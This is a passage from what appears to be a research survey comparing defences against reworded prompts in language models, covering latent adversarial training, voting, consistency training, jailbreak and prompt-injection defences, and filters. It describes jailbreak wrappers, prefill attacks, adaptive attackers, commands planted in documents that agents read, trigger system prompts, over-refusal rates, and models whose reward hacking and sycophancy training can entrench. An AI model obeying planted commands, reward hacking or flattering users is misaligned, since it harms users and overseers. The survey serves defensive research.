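|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5 | 97.5 | 85.0 | 100.0 | 98.8 |
| Perturbed token vectors | 25.0 | 55.0 | 12.5 | 67.5 | 50.0 |
| LAT, kept close to the original model | 62.5 | 85.0 | 45.0 | 97.5 | 93.2 |
| LAT, mixed with ordinary fine-tuning | 30.0 | 27.5 | 20.0 | 52.5 | 38.4 |
| Rewordings alone | 2.5 | 15.0 | 55.0 | 77.5 | 94.0 |
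| Rewordings and perturbations, in separate batches | 2.5 | 15.0 | 10.0 | 22.5 | 47.2 |
| Perturbations added to rewordings | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.5 | 15.0 | 74.0 |

Training on perturbations of the original request left the model fairly vulnerable to rewordings, and training on rewordings alone left it vulnerable to suffixes. This is what one would expect if small perturbations around a request don't reach its rewordings. The PAP column makes the last three methods look better than they are, since their training used the same kind of attack. PAIR is a fairer test because none of the methods used it in training, and the combined method did best there too. The scores differ in steps of 2.5 points, which implies about 40 requests, so only the large differences are informative.

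The LAT rows may also understate what LAT can do, because they come from models trained for the *MixAT* paper. On Llama-3-8B, 40.0% of requests were vulnerable to at least one attack with LAT weights published by others, compared with 67.5% for the LAT model trained for the paper. The combined method also reduced the share of harmless requests answered, to 74.0% on Zephyr and from 98.0% to 40.0% on Llama-3-8B.

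These experiments concern refusals. For everyday questions, the equivalent would be to write a few paraphrases of each query and add LAP's perturbation to them. This would sacrifice one of LAP's advantages, that it needs no paraphrases, but it would remove the doubt about whether the model ever trains on anything close to a paraphrase.

### Cheaper ways to train

LAT avoids searching through words, but it still runs the model several times to find each perturbation. A simpler version perturbs only the token vectors, not the deeper layers, as in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024), the source of the token-vector method in the table above.

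Another goal is to reduce the number of examples needed. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) says LAT needs more than 150,000 examples, and reports similar robustness with about a thousandth as many by training on statements about personality instead of harmful requests. A related paper, *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026), describes the procedure, in which a perturbation pushes the model to agree with an undesirable statement about itself and training teaches it to keep disagreeing. The aim is to give the model a general disposition that resists many attacks. The method seems unlikely to help with a question about spam or mathematics, where the model's character isn't the problem.

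He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, reduce the work in each step of LAT by about 30%. They make two changes:

- **A smaller model for the search.** They remove a quarter of the neurons in the blocks that process each token separately, find the perturbation on this reduced copy, and apply it to the full model. They keep the neurons with the largest product of activation and gradient, since these most affect the loss. The choice matters: with random removal, attacks on the trained model succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 33% under their rule.
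- **A small correction in place of full training.** They freeze the model and train a module that adjusts hidden states at one layer within a few directions. It has at most 0.02% as many trainable parameters as the full model.

The more efficient method is somewhat less robust than standard LAT. On film reviews, suffixes found by search fooled the three undefended classifiers at least 97% of the time. After standard LAT the rates were 2%, 10% and 14%, and after the more efficient method they were 15%, 26% and 33%.

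Where the correction is applied also matters. Attacks on the smallest model succeeded 61% of the time when the correction covered only the last token, and 26% when it covered the last 20 tokens. He and colleagues prove that correcting only the last token generally can't block the attack, because later layers also use information from the uncorrected tokens before it. Corrections in the final layers worked poorly too. A paraphrase changes words throughout a prompt, so a defence against it would presumably have to cover the whole prompt, which might reduce the saving.

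He et al. tested classifiers on film reviews, spam and a password-matching task, against strings of tokens that were either random or found by search, and mostly placed at the end of the text. They did not test paraphrases or open-ended answers. Their use of a reduced model for the search is the part most likely to carry over to LAP, because LAP's inner loop also runs the network repeatedly to adjust each perturbation. However, researchers would need to check that a perturbation that barely changes the loss in the reduced model also barely changes it in the full one.

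## Which works better when both kinds are tested on the same questions?

Two papers test both kinds of defence on the RobustAlpacaEval requests, and their results seem to conflict. Cao and colleagues got the best worst-case results from voting, an inference-time method. Fu and Barez found that inference-time methods did no better than ordinary fine-tuning, and they recommend LAP, their own training method.

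### Voting and distillation on chat models

Cao and colleagues compared three methods: voting over all eleven wordings of a request; self-refinement, in which the model rewrites a prompt before answering it; and swarm distillation, which trains the model to repeat its own answers across wordings. They distilled on 10,000 requests and stopped training when the model's confidence in its answers began to vary more from one wording to another. The table gives win-rates in percent for the three Llama-2 chat models.

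| Method | 7B worst | 7B average | 13B worst | 13B average | 70B worst | 70B average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.42 | 19.52 | 4.83 | 23.97 | 9.38 | 29.18 |
| Self-refinement | 1.05 | 9.48 | 1.32 | 10.82 | 1.02 | 15.65 |
| Voting | 22.35 | 22.35 | 17.26 | 17.26 | 31.36 | 31.36 |
| Swarm distillation | 3.89 | 19.31 | 5.99 | 22.09 | 7.99 | 26.44 |

On the worst wording, voting beat distillation by 11 to 23 points, mostly because voting gives every wording the same answer. By average win-rate, voting was 3 points ahead on the 7B model and 5 ahead on the 70B, but 5 behind on the 13B.

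Voting lowered the 13B model's average win-rate by 6.7 points, more than a quarter of its value. Cao and colleagues don't explain the loss, and it may be due to chance. Voting produces one answer per request, so each voting score is based on only 100 answers and has a standard error of up to 4 or 5 points. The gains of 2 to 3 points in the other two models' averages are just as uncertain.

Distillation had two opposing effects on the worst score. It made scores vary less between wordings, which raises the minimum, but it also lowered the average, which pulls the minimum down. With the lowest of eleven scores about 1.586 standard deviations below the mean, as before, the expected change in the worst score is:

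13B: −1.88 + 1.586 × 1.95 ≈ +1.2 (measured: +1.2)

70B: −2.74 + 1.586 × 0.78 ≈ −1.5 (measured: −1.4)

The 7B model did not fit this pattern. Its worst score should have risen by about 0.7 points and instead fell by 1.5.

### LAP against seven alternatives

Fu and Barez started from base models, which have had no training in following instructions, and fine-tuned them on a public set of good answers. The training-time defences change this fine-tuning, while the inference-time defences run on the model after ordinary fine-tuning. For data augmentation and prompt consistency (their version of swarm distillation), they added one paraphrase of each of 10,000 queries. In universal self-consistency, the model wrote four drafts and chose one. Mixture-of-agents used two layers, each with four copies of the model. The Llama-2-13b results come from 40 randomly chosen requests, and the other results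 come from all 100.

| Method | Llama-3-8b worst | Llama-3-8b average | Mistral-7b worst | Mistral-7b average | Llama-2-13b worst | Llama-2-13b average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.44 | 15.39 | 0.01 | 12.62 | 0.04 | 13.24 |
| Data augmentation | 1.77 | 13.75 | 1.64 | 12.38 | 2.50 | 13.34 |
| Prompt consistency | 3.09 | 11.64 | 1.00 | 10.50 | 1.36 | 12.99 |
| LAT | 2.04 | 14.98 | 1.38 | 12.06 | 2.50 | 13.81 |
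| LAP | 1.99 | 15.48 | 1.59 | 14.05 | 4.01 | 14.08 |
| Universal self-consistency | 1.01 | 15.22 | 1.85 | 12.25 | 1.77 | 14.81 |
| Self-refinement | 1.00 | 6.74 | 0.00 | 7.40 | 2.50 | 5.64 |
| Mixture-of-agents | 0.00 | 12.19 | 0.00 | 8.18 | 0.00 | 7.82 |

LAP has the best worst-case score only on Llama-2-13b. Prompt consistency leads on Llama-3-8b, and universal self-consistency, an inference-time method, leads on Mistral-7b. LAP does better on average scores, ranking first on two models and second on the third, but its lead over ordinary fine-tuning on Llama-3-8b is only 0.09 points. The worst-case improvement over ordinary fine-tuning claimed in the abstract is 0.5 to 4 points, and the 4-point figure comes from the test with 40 requests.

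Self-refinement and mixture-of-agents lowered the average on every model, which is consistent with the conclusion that inference-time methods have no advantage. The results for universal self-consistency are less consistent with it. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, universal self-consistency had a higher worst-case score on two of the three models, and its average was 1.6 points higher on Llama-2-13b and within 0.4 points on the others.

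The set-up also gave the inference-time methods little chance to work. They all relied on a small, lightly trained model to rewrite prompts or judge drafts. Fu and Barez suggest that this explains the poor results of self-refinement and mixture-of-agents, and that Llama-2-13b gained from universal self-consistency because it was better at comparing drafts. Their published prompt for universal self-consistency lists the four drafts but not the user's question, so unless the code added the question separately, the model had to choose an answer without it.

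The baselines did not include voting over paraphrases. Universal self-consistency does not test the same thing, because all four of its drafts answered the same wording. Voting would probably have had the highest worst-case scores by a wide margin, mostly because it gives every wording the same answer. Even with only half the average win-rate of ordinary fine-tuning, its worst-case scores would have been between 6 and 8, higher than any in the table.

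### How many questions would settle it?

The worst-case scores depend on very few requests. A score of 3.09% on 100 requests means that the worst-case win-rates add up to 3.09, equivalent to winning about three requests outright and losing the rest. Several scores are close to whole numbers of requests, and the 2.50% that appears three times for Llama-2-13b is exactly one request in 40, so most worst answers probably had a win-rate near 0, with one or two near 1. LAP's lead of 1.51 points over the next-best methods on Llama-2-13b is equivalent to 0.6 of a request.

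This evidence is weak because the gaps between methods are small enough to be due to chance. If two methods are equally good, each request on which only one succeeds is equally likely to favour either. The probability that six such requests all favour the same method is 2 × (1/2)⁶ ≈ 0.03, while for five it is 0.06. A difference therefore needs at least six requests in one method's favour, and none in the other's, to pass the usual 5% threshold. The largest worst-case gap on Llama-3-8b is equivalent to three requests, and the gaps on the other two models are smaller.

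The number of requests needed to detect a true difference d is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / d²

V is the variance, across requests, of the difference between the two methods' scores. The constants correspond to a 5% threshold and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Take worst-case win-rates of 2% and 3%, and treat each request as a win or a loss. If the two methods win on unrelated requests:

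V = 0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.97 ≈ 0.049, so n ≈ 3,800

If the better method wins every request that the other wins, V falls to about 0.01 and n, the required number of requests, to about 800. Detecting a one-point difference in worst-case performance therefore takes roughly 800 to 3,800 requests, and RobustAlpacaEval has only 100. By the same formula, about 50 requests would be enough to detect the 22-point gain from voting on Llama-2-70b-chat. That measured gain is real, but it may not carry over to deployed systems.

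Average win-rates are less noisy because each request contributes eleven answers. If scores for one request have a standard deviation of 15 points, V is at least 2 × 0.15² / 11 ≈ 0.004, and detecting a one-point difference takes at least 300 requests. It would take more if the methods did well on different requests, which seems likely.

LAP's worst-case win-rate on Llama-3-8b was 1.99% in this comparison but 4.98% in the ablation table, which is another sign of noise. The difference is nearly as large as the range across all eight methods here, and the appendix doesn't explain it. The appendix lists one set of fine-tuning settings for Llama-3-8b, but not the limit on the loss, the share of adversarial examples or the layer used for either table.

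The ablation row labelled p = 0 may be ordinary fine-tuning. If it is, ordinary fine-tuning also scored about 3 points higher in the ablation than in the main comparison (4.67% against 1.44%), and both methods' averages rose by 2 to 2.5 points. A change in the judge or in the sampling of answers could raise both methods' scores, whereas a better setting for LAP would not raise those of ordinary fine-tuning.

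### Why the two papers disagree

The papers mostly agree about the two methods they both tested. Self-refinement cut the average win-rate by 41% to 57% on all six models, the most consistent result in either paper. Training for consistency also lowered the average on all six, by 0.2 to 3.8 points. The papers give opposite impressions mainly because only Cao and colleagues tested voting and only Fu and Barez tested LAP.

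The models also started from very different levels. Llama-2-13b-chat, which Meta had trained extensively for conversation, had an average win-rate of 23.97% and a worst-case win-rate of 4.83%. Llama-2-13b, after Fu and Barez fine-tuned it, had 13.24% and 0.04%. A method that chooses between drafts can achieve little if the model seldom writes a good one. A worst-case score close to zero also has no room to fall, so the test can't show whether a defence does harm.

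Cao and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and compared answers with GPT-4 Turbo's own, while Fu and Barez used GPT-4o-mini and compared answers with GPT-4's. Win-rates from the two papers are therefore not on the same scale, and part of the gap between the two versions of Llama-2-13b may come from the judges. Fu and Barez also sampled at a temperature of 1.0, so some of their worst-case failures were probably due to chance, and training on paraphrases cannot prevent those.

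A fair experiment would generate paraphrases from each user's wording and vote over them, with both an ordinarily fine-tuned model and one trained with LAP. It would use one judge and at least a thousand requests. Neither paper reports an experiment close to this.

### Examples in the prompt against varied training

Sadrieh and Štefánik (*Prompt-Robust Language Models*, 2026) made a more controlled comparison with newer models, though they used templates for standard datasets rather than users' own requests. They trained four Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models, with up to 8 billion parameters, on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others with different kinds of task. For the inference-time alternative, they gave the original base models four worked examples in the prompt. They scored answers with Rouge-L, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the reference answer's word sequence appears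 in the model's answer.

On three of the four models, worked examples did worse than fine-tuning with a single template per dataset. Llama-3.2-1B averaged 0.192 with examples and 0.479 after fine-tuning, largely because the untrained model didn't follow the required format. Qwen3-8B was much stronger before training, and it averaged 0.660 with examples and 0.634 after single-template fine-tuning. Training it on several templates gave an average of up to 0.673. The best versions of that training scored 0.477 to 0.485 on the worst template, compared with 0.469 for the examples.

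Sadrieh and Štefánik included a control that many earlier studies lack. They trained a single-template model for five passes through the data, to match the number of training steps in the multi-template versions. It still did worse, so the variety of templates accounts for at least part of the gain. The most reliable method was a very simple one that used only one template in each batch of training examples. It raised the worst-template score from 0.210 to 0.363 on Llama-3.2-1B and from 0.308 to 0.449 on Qwen3-0.6B. But on Llama-3.1-8B, several multi-template methods significantly lowered the worst score.

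Putting all the templates for an example in the same batch worked less well. The researchers calculated the weight changes each template would produce and found that the direction of change differed between templates for 57% to 64% of the weights. A mixed batch averages these conflicting changes, so some of them cancel out.

The study also tested two more elaborate training methods from earlier papers, Qiang and colleagues' penalty on differing outputs and Yan and colleagues' contrastive loss. Neither reliably beat training on varied templates alone. The contrastive loss clearly separated the hidden states of different examples when the correct answer followed the prompt, as it does in training. But a deployed model has only the prompt, and at the end of the prompt, before any answer, the advantage almost vanished. The researchers did not tune the contrastive method's own settings, so tuning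 might improve its results. With every training method they tried, the gap between the best and worst templates remained at 40% to 57% of performance.

The choice of score can change which method performs best. When Sadrieh and Štefánik instead took the listed option with the highest probability as the model's answer, the penalty on differing outputs had the highest average and worst-case accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) warns that a model can look robust by this measure and still be brittle when it writes its own answers. Hua and colleagues found that scoring by option probabilities can also exaggerate sensitivity to wording, so it can either overstate or understate robustness.

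### When code can check the answer

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, used a larger benchmark of 541 instructions with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum word count. Each instruction comes in ten versions: the original, three paraphrases, three with an extra requirement, and three that change the task or requirement slightly. A model passes an instruction only if it satisfies all ten. GPT-5 satisfied the original for 95.9% of instructions, the original and all three paraphrases for 90.4%, and all ten versions for 78.4%, so paraphrasing caused less than a third of the drop.

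The researchers tried defences of both kinds:

- **Fine-tuning.** Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on new variants of the benchmark's instructions steadily raised its pass rate, to above 45%. Training on general instructions lowered it slightly. The useful training data closely resembled the test, since the researchers removed only exact matches.
- **Longer reasoning.** This usually helped, most of all with GPT-5-mini, but it made Qwen3-32B less reliable.
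- **Rejection sampling.** The model writes several answers and a program keeps one that meets the requirements. With three answers per prompt, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B both overtook Llama-3.3-70B, the best open model without this help, which passed 71.0%.

Dong and colleagues call rejection sampling the most effective of these methods, but their results for it relied on a checker that recognises right answers. If a model satisfies each prompt 90% of the time, independently, it passes all ten versions 35% of the time (0.9 to the power of 10). With three attempts per prompt and a perfect checker, it passes all ten 99% of the time. Most requests, such as those for advice or an essay, have no such checker. The quoted results for fine-tuning and rejection sampling also come from different models, so they don't show how the two methods would compare on the same model.

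The same paper reports a more hopeful result on predicting failures than Cao and colleagues did. Given one prompt that the model would follow and one that it wouldn't, a simple probe of the hidden states identified which was which about 76% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But the two prompts usually came from different instructions, so the probe may have detected hard tasks rather than bad wordings.

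### Repairing a damaged instruction

*Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of defence on three classification tasks with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Flan-T5 Large. An automated search changed words or characters in the instruction to lower accuracy as much as possible. The table gives the share of accuracy lost.

| Defence | Kind | Lost to word swaps (%) | Lost to character edits (%) |
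|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 17.4 | 7.7 |
| Majority vote over several repaired instructions | Inference | 13.0 | 3.7 |
| Model repairs the instruction, up to five times | Inference | 12.5 | 1.5 |
| Training to match hidden states | Training | 11.3 | 5.3 |
| Fine-tuned model repairs the instruction, up to five times | Both | 7.2 | 3.0 |

Word swaps are closer to paraphrases than character edits are, although not all of them read fluently; one changed "Evaluate the sentiment" to "Estimating the emotion". Training the model to match hidden states did slightly better than either of the purely inference-time methods against word swaps, but worse than both against character edits. A combination of the two kinds, which uses a model fine-tuned to repair the instruction, had the best overall result.

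Rewriting worked here even though self-refinement failed on RobustAlpacaEval. This is probably because a damaged instruction has a definite original to restore, and the prompt included examples of such repairs, whereas a fluent request has no visible error to correct. The two trained methods may also have had an advantage, because some of their training data came from PromptBench, the library that supplied the test instructions.

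## Do the defences hold when the rewording targets safety training?

Refusing most wordings of a request gives little protection against someone who keeps rewording it until the model complies. Even if a model refuses 99% of wordings, an attacker who tries 200 at random has an 87% chance of finding one that works, and an attacker who learns from each refusal will need fewer attempts.

The attacker can also adapt to the defence. Researchers can test a defended model with a stored list of attacks (a fixed test) or search for new attacks with the defence in place (an adaptive test). *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks get past defences against both jailbreaks (prompts that make a model fulfil requests it should refuse) and prompt injections (commands planted in text that the model reads on a user's behalf). A low attack success rate in a fixed test may therefore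 mean only that old attacks have stopped working.

Few experiments test paraphrase alone, partly because harmful paraphrases are hard to produce. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) notes that a safety-trained model asked to reword a harmful request tends to refuse or distort it. The researchers therefore prepared their rewordings in advance, for example by machine-translating each request into a distant language and back, and sent the same text to every model. Three of their four kinds of rewording used the same Chinese translation software, so similar results across them may partly reflect that software. Most tests of defences instead use wrapped prompts or planted commands, or let an attacker combine rewording with other tactics.

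### Training a model to ignore a wrapper

At Google DeepMind, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared two ways of training a model to treat a wrapped prompt like the plain request inside it. Output-level consistency training has three steps:

1. The model answers the plain request with its current weights.
2. The developer puts the request in a wrapper, such as a role-play frame.
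3. Fine-tuning teaches the model to give its answer from step 1 to the wrapped prompt.

If the model refuses the plain request, it learns to refuse the wrapped one too. Nobody has to write the refusals, and they always match the developer's current policy.

Activation-level consistency training uses only the prompts and matches hidden states:

loss = the average over layers and shared tokens of ‖h(wrapped) − h₀(plain)‖²

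Here h₀ is the hidden state of the original model, which stays fixed, so training only moves the wrapped prompt's hidden state towards the plain prompt's. Because the two prompts differ in length, the loss covers only the tokens they share at the end. Training on all token positions made the model behave erratically.

A preliminary experiment suggested that matching hidden states could work. Irpan and colleagues altered exam questions by adding a user's preference for a wrong answer, then copied the hidden states from the model's run on the plain question into its run on the altered one. With this copying, Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, resisted the wrong suggestion on 86% of questions, up from 49%. Copying at a single layer raised the share only to 65%.

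For harmful requests, the researchers trained each model on about 800 to 1,300 cases in which it had refused the plain request but complied with the wrapped one. The table gives results for Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched off. The first two columns show attack success rates on harmful requests, and the last two show the share of harmless but harmful-looking requests that the model answered.

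| Training | ClearHarm (% success) | WildguardTest (% success) | XSTest (% answered) | WildJailbreak (% answered) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 47.2 | 89.5 | 98.1 |
| Fine-tuning on an older model's answers | 11.2 | 13.9 | 82.6 | 87.5 |
| Preference training | 3.5 | 8.1 | 83.7 | 63.8 |
| Activation-level consistency | 52.2 | 24.0 | 81.4 | 95.2 |
| Output-level consistency | 2.9 | 8.4 | 77.9 | 73.1 |

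Averaged over the benchmarks, attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time after output-level training, and the model answered 75.5% of the harmless requests. After activation-level training, the figures were 38.1% and 88.3%. Without either kind of training, the model answered 93.8% of the harmless requests, so output-level training made it refuse about 18 more of every 100. This increase overstates the effect on ordinary users, who seldom send requests that look harmful. The two tests also contain only 191 requests in total. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding examples of harmless requests with helpful answers would reduce over-refusal, but they left such examples out to compare the methods in isolation.

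The method's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning is less clear than the fall in attack success on ClearHarm suggests. After training on answers from the previous model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, attacks had an average success rate of 12.6% and the model answered 85.1% of harmless requests. A developer worried about over-refusal might prefer that result. Much of the protection seems to come from training on wrapped requests paired with refusals, regardless of which model wrote the refusals.

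The effect of activation-level training also varied widely between models. On Gemma 2 27B, it cut attack success on ClearHarm from 71.3% to 13.5% with no increase in over-refusal, but on Gemma 3 4B the rate fell only from 88.8% to 72.4%. On Gemini, adding activation-level training to output-level training barely changed the result.

All of this is indirect evidence about paraphrase, because a reworded request has no wrapper for the model to ignore. The tests also used a fixed set of attacks, although it included some kinds of wrapper that the models had not seen in training.

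Refusal training can fail when a harmful request is never stated directly. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two safety-trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Both gave only safe responses when the text stated the harmful aim directly. When they had to infer the aim from scattered fragments, 18% of one version's responses and 45% of the other's were unsafe. Scattering a request changes it much more than paraphrasing does, but both remove the wording that the model has learned to refuse.

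### Complete rewrites and an adaptive attacker

Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) came closer to testing paraphrase in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*. They applied both consistency methods to five open reasoning models, using pairs of a plain harmful request and a complete rewrite of it. Most of the rewrites came from PAIR, the prompt-revising attack. The rewrites typically give the request an innocent purpose, so they change its framing as well as its wording.

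The two prompts in a pair have no user text in common, so activation-level training acts on about six tokens that the chat software inserts between the user's message and the model's reply. At these tokens, the hidden states can carry information about the whole request, and the model has not yet started to reason. Each model was trained on about 100 pairs and 100 ordinary instructions.

For the adaptive test, the researchers trained a separate attacking model against each defended model by trial and error. The attacker wrote a prompt, received the reply and a score for the reply's harmfulness, and revised the prompt. It had up to 40 attempts per request, and one success counted as breaking the defence. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

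| Model | Fixed: no defence | Fixed: activation-level | Fixed: output-level | Adaptive: no defence | Adaptive: activation-level | Adaptive: output-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.2 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 94 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6 | 0.0 | 18.4 | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.2 | 2.4 | 51.0 | 100 | 14 | 36 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 73.5 | 11.2 | 14.3 | 88 | 33 | 57 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 97 | 0 | 15 |

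Under adaptive attack, activation-level training held up better than output-level training on four of the five models, the reverse of the ranking on Gemini. Shah and colleagues attribute the difference to reasoning. Output-level training teaches the model to reproduce a whole chain of reasoning that ends in a refusal, so it may fail if an attack diverts that reasoning, whereas activation-level training acts before the reasoning starts.

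They tested this explanation by replacing each defended model's reasoning with pro-compliance reasoning from the undefended model. Models with activation-level training still refused at least 98% of the time, while most of those with output-level training lost their protection. They could also reproduce or undo the defence in the two Qwen models by adding or subtracting a single direction in the hidden states, but this worked only partly in the other three models.

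The near-zero attack success rates probably overstate the protection. An attacker trained by trial and error needs some successes to learn from, and a model that almost always refuses provides few. Against Qwen3-1.7B with output-level training, the adaptive attacker succeeded on 36% of requests, whereas 51% of the fixed attacks worked. An attacker who knew both methods would use the better one. The adaptive attacker also practised on only 15 requests, and Shah and colleagues did not test attacks that use the defended model's weights.

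Activation-level training lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 3 to 8 points, compared with 0.4 to 2.4 points for output-level training. Over-refusal is the more important side effect to check when the refusal rate is this high, but MMLU can't detect it because its questions rarely look like harmful requests.

### When the answer to the plain prompt is bad

Consistency training extends whatever the model does on the plain prompt to reworded versions of it. Irpan and colleagues avoided teaching bad behaviour by training only on cases where the model had refused the plain request. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* tests what happens when the starting behaviour is faulty. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute fine-tuned open models to produce 108 deliberately faulty versions, then applied seven kinds of consistency training.

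The table shows how the two methods described above changed the rate of each fault, in percentage points, averaged over 20 runs.

| Fault | Activation-level | Output-level |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (gaming a test instead of doing the task) | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment (broad bad behaviour after narrow training on bad advice) | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Reliance on misleading patterns in the training data | +9.5 | −13.2 |
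| Sycophancy (confirming a user's wrong answer) | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Activation-level training reduced sycophancy in 2 of 20 runs. Output-level training reduced it in 7 of 20, which could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that consistency training removes faults that vary from prompt to prompt and reinforces stable ones. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed template of praise and agreement, while reward hacking took many forms.

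That may be only part of the explanation. As a control for the methods that generate training answers, the researchers fine-tuned models on their own most likely answers, without selecting or comparing them. Reward hacking fell by 7.1 points and sycophancy hardly changed. Training on the model's own output therefore provides some of the benefit even without the consistency step, but the increase in sycophancy seems to depend on that step.

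The effect of consistency training also depends on the starting model. In the Llama 3.1 comparison, it raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in base models but left it unchanged in the instruction-tuned versions. Irpan and colleagues, who started with well-behaved chat models, found that both methods usually reduced sycophancy. Consistency training is therefore riskiest when developers apply it early, before the model behaves well on plain prompts.

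Harmful compliance also rose, although the training did not target it. The average score on StrongREJECT, which measures useful help with harmful requests, rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and scores increased in 489 of 494 runs. Several starting models had no refusal training, so their scores near zero may reflect useless answers more than refusals, and part of the rise may come from better writing. Even so, the result supports the researchers' advice to repeat safety tests after consistency training.

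*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, by Gautam, Shah and colleagues, extends the approach to two other parts of the network. One new method matches values inside the blocks that process each token separately. The other matches attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it. Both performed about as well as earlier methods on sycophancy and jailbreaks, but none of the methods suited every attack.

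In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the beginning of the model's reply. This added text doesn't change the prompt's hidden states, so training the model to match them with and without it has no effect. Output-level training stopped the attack completely, while the two new methods barely helped. Shah and colleagues found the opposite when they replaced a model's reasoning, but their prompts were jailbreaks of the kind that activation-level training had taught the model to refuse.

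Training against one problem can worsen another. Gautam and colleagues used output-level training to keep a Gemma model calm and engaged after users repeatedly rejected its answers. The model then became worse at refusing jailbreaks, presumably because it had learned to keep engaging under pressure. Training on jailbreaks, however, reduced sycophancy.

One of Gautam and colleagues' experiments involves paraphrase. Some developers fine-tune a model on bad examples under a special system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, so that the model links the bad behaviour to that prompt. The prompt, or a close paraphrase of it, can later bring the behaviour back. Gautam and colleagues treated the prompt as a wrapper and trained the model to answer as it would without it. This reduced bad behaviour under the original prompt and under paraphrased and indirect versions of it.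 The result is encouraging, but the experiment reworded only the system prompt, not the user's request.

### Filters and detectors

A company can also put a filter in front of the model. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (Maiorano, 2026) measured how well filters and other controls work against reworded attacks. The attacks came from the OWASP Top 10, a community-maintained list of security risks for language-model applications. The filter blocked any prompt that matched one of eight patterns of suspicious words. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote five paraphrases of each of 60 attack prompts.

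The filter blocked 4 of 20 original jailbreaks (20%) but only 5 of 100 paraphrased ones (5%). It blocked 2 of 8 original attempts to extract the system prompt (25%) and none of 40 paraphrases. Maiorano had told the paraphraser to avoid the words that triggered the filter, so the block rate was almost certain to fall. More surprisingly, the filter missed most attacks even before they were reworded.

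Budget controls, such as limits on answer length and on requests per second, blocked 0% of attacks both before and after paraphrasing, once the attacks arrived slowly enough to stay under the request limit. Maiorano also concludes from this unchanged rate that budget controls withstand paraphrasing. Because these controls ignore wording, paraphrasing can't weaken them, but nor can they recognise a harmful request.

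In another test, Gemini 2.5 Flash behind the same filter had the same block rates, and Maiorano infers from this that the model's own safety training added no measurable protection. The test counted a reply as blocked only if it contained the filter's standard refusal phrase or an error code, so it could have missed refusals that Gemini worded differently.

A trained detector can look beyond particular words. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, built one that removes planted commands from documents before an AI agent reads them. It classifies each sentence using two vectors from a standard text encoder φ:

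φ( sentence )

φ( query + document ) − φ( query + document without the sentence )

The second vector represents what the sentence adds, given the user's query and the rest of the document. A command to send money stands out in a restaurant review, even if worded politely, but may belong in an email about an unpaid bill.

The researchers then hardened the detector with adversarial training:

loss = α × (error on altered attacks) + (1 − α) × (error on original attacks and harmless text)

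In one version of the altered attacks, a language model paraphrased the planted commands. In the other, the training procedure added a small worst-case perturbation to the vectors, much as LAT does to hidden states. A higher α makes the detector harder to evade but more likely to delete harmless sentences.

The table shows results before any adversarial training on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks. In the adaptive test, an automated search rewrote the planted commands to try to get past each agent's defences.

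| Defence | Tasks completed with no attack (%) | Fixed attack (% success) | Adaptive attack (% success) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8 | 59.6 | 52.5 |
| DataFilter | 64.2 | 12.8 | 33.8 |
| PIGuard | 44.5 | 0.0 | 26.7 |
| PromptLocate | 60.5 | 43.8 | 21.0 |
| Progent | 62.0 | 7.9 | 7.8 |
| New detector | 57.6 | 0.0 | 8.0 |

PIGuard blocked every attack in the fixed test but let through more than a quarter of the adaptive attacks. However, the adaptive attacks succeeded less often than the fixed ones when there was no defence, and only half as often against PromptLocate. The higher of a defence's two attack success rates is therefore the safer estimate of its weakness.

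Progent, which restricts what the agent may do with its tools, did slightly better than the new detector here under adaptive attack. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with longer tasks and unfamiliar tools, attacks succeeded about 8% of the time against both defences. But with no attack, the agent completed only 6.7% of tasks under Progent, compared with 36.7% with the detector. AgentDyn is the fairer test of the detector, because the detector's training examples were modelled on AgentDojo.

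Adversarial training reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks on AgentDojo to 0%, with a modest drop in completed tasks. The tradeoff varied by application. In banking, the agent became much safer and completed almost as many tasks as before, while on GitHub it completed far fewer and became only slightly safer.

Training on written paraphrases and training on perturbed vectors gave almost the same trade-off, though paraphrases preserved slightly more completed tasks. This supports the idea behind LAT and LAP that perturbations can substitute for real rewordings. But the detector is a small classifier on top of a fixed encoder, and perturbations may be a poorer substitute inside a full language model. Both kinds of training helped against an attacker who searches for rewordings that fool the detector, even though neither included such a search.

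### Inference-time and training-time defences on one system

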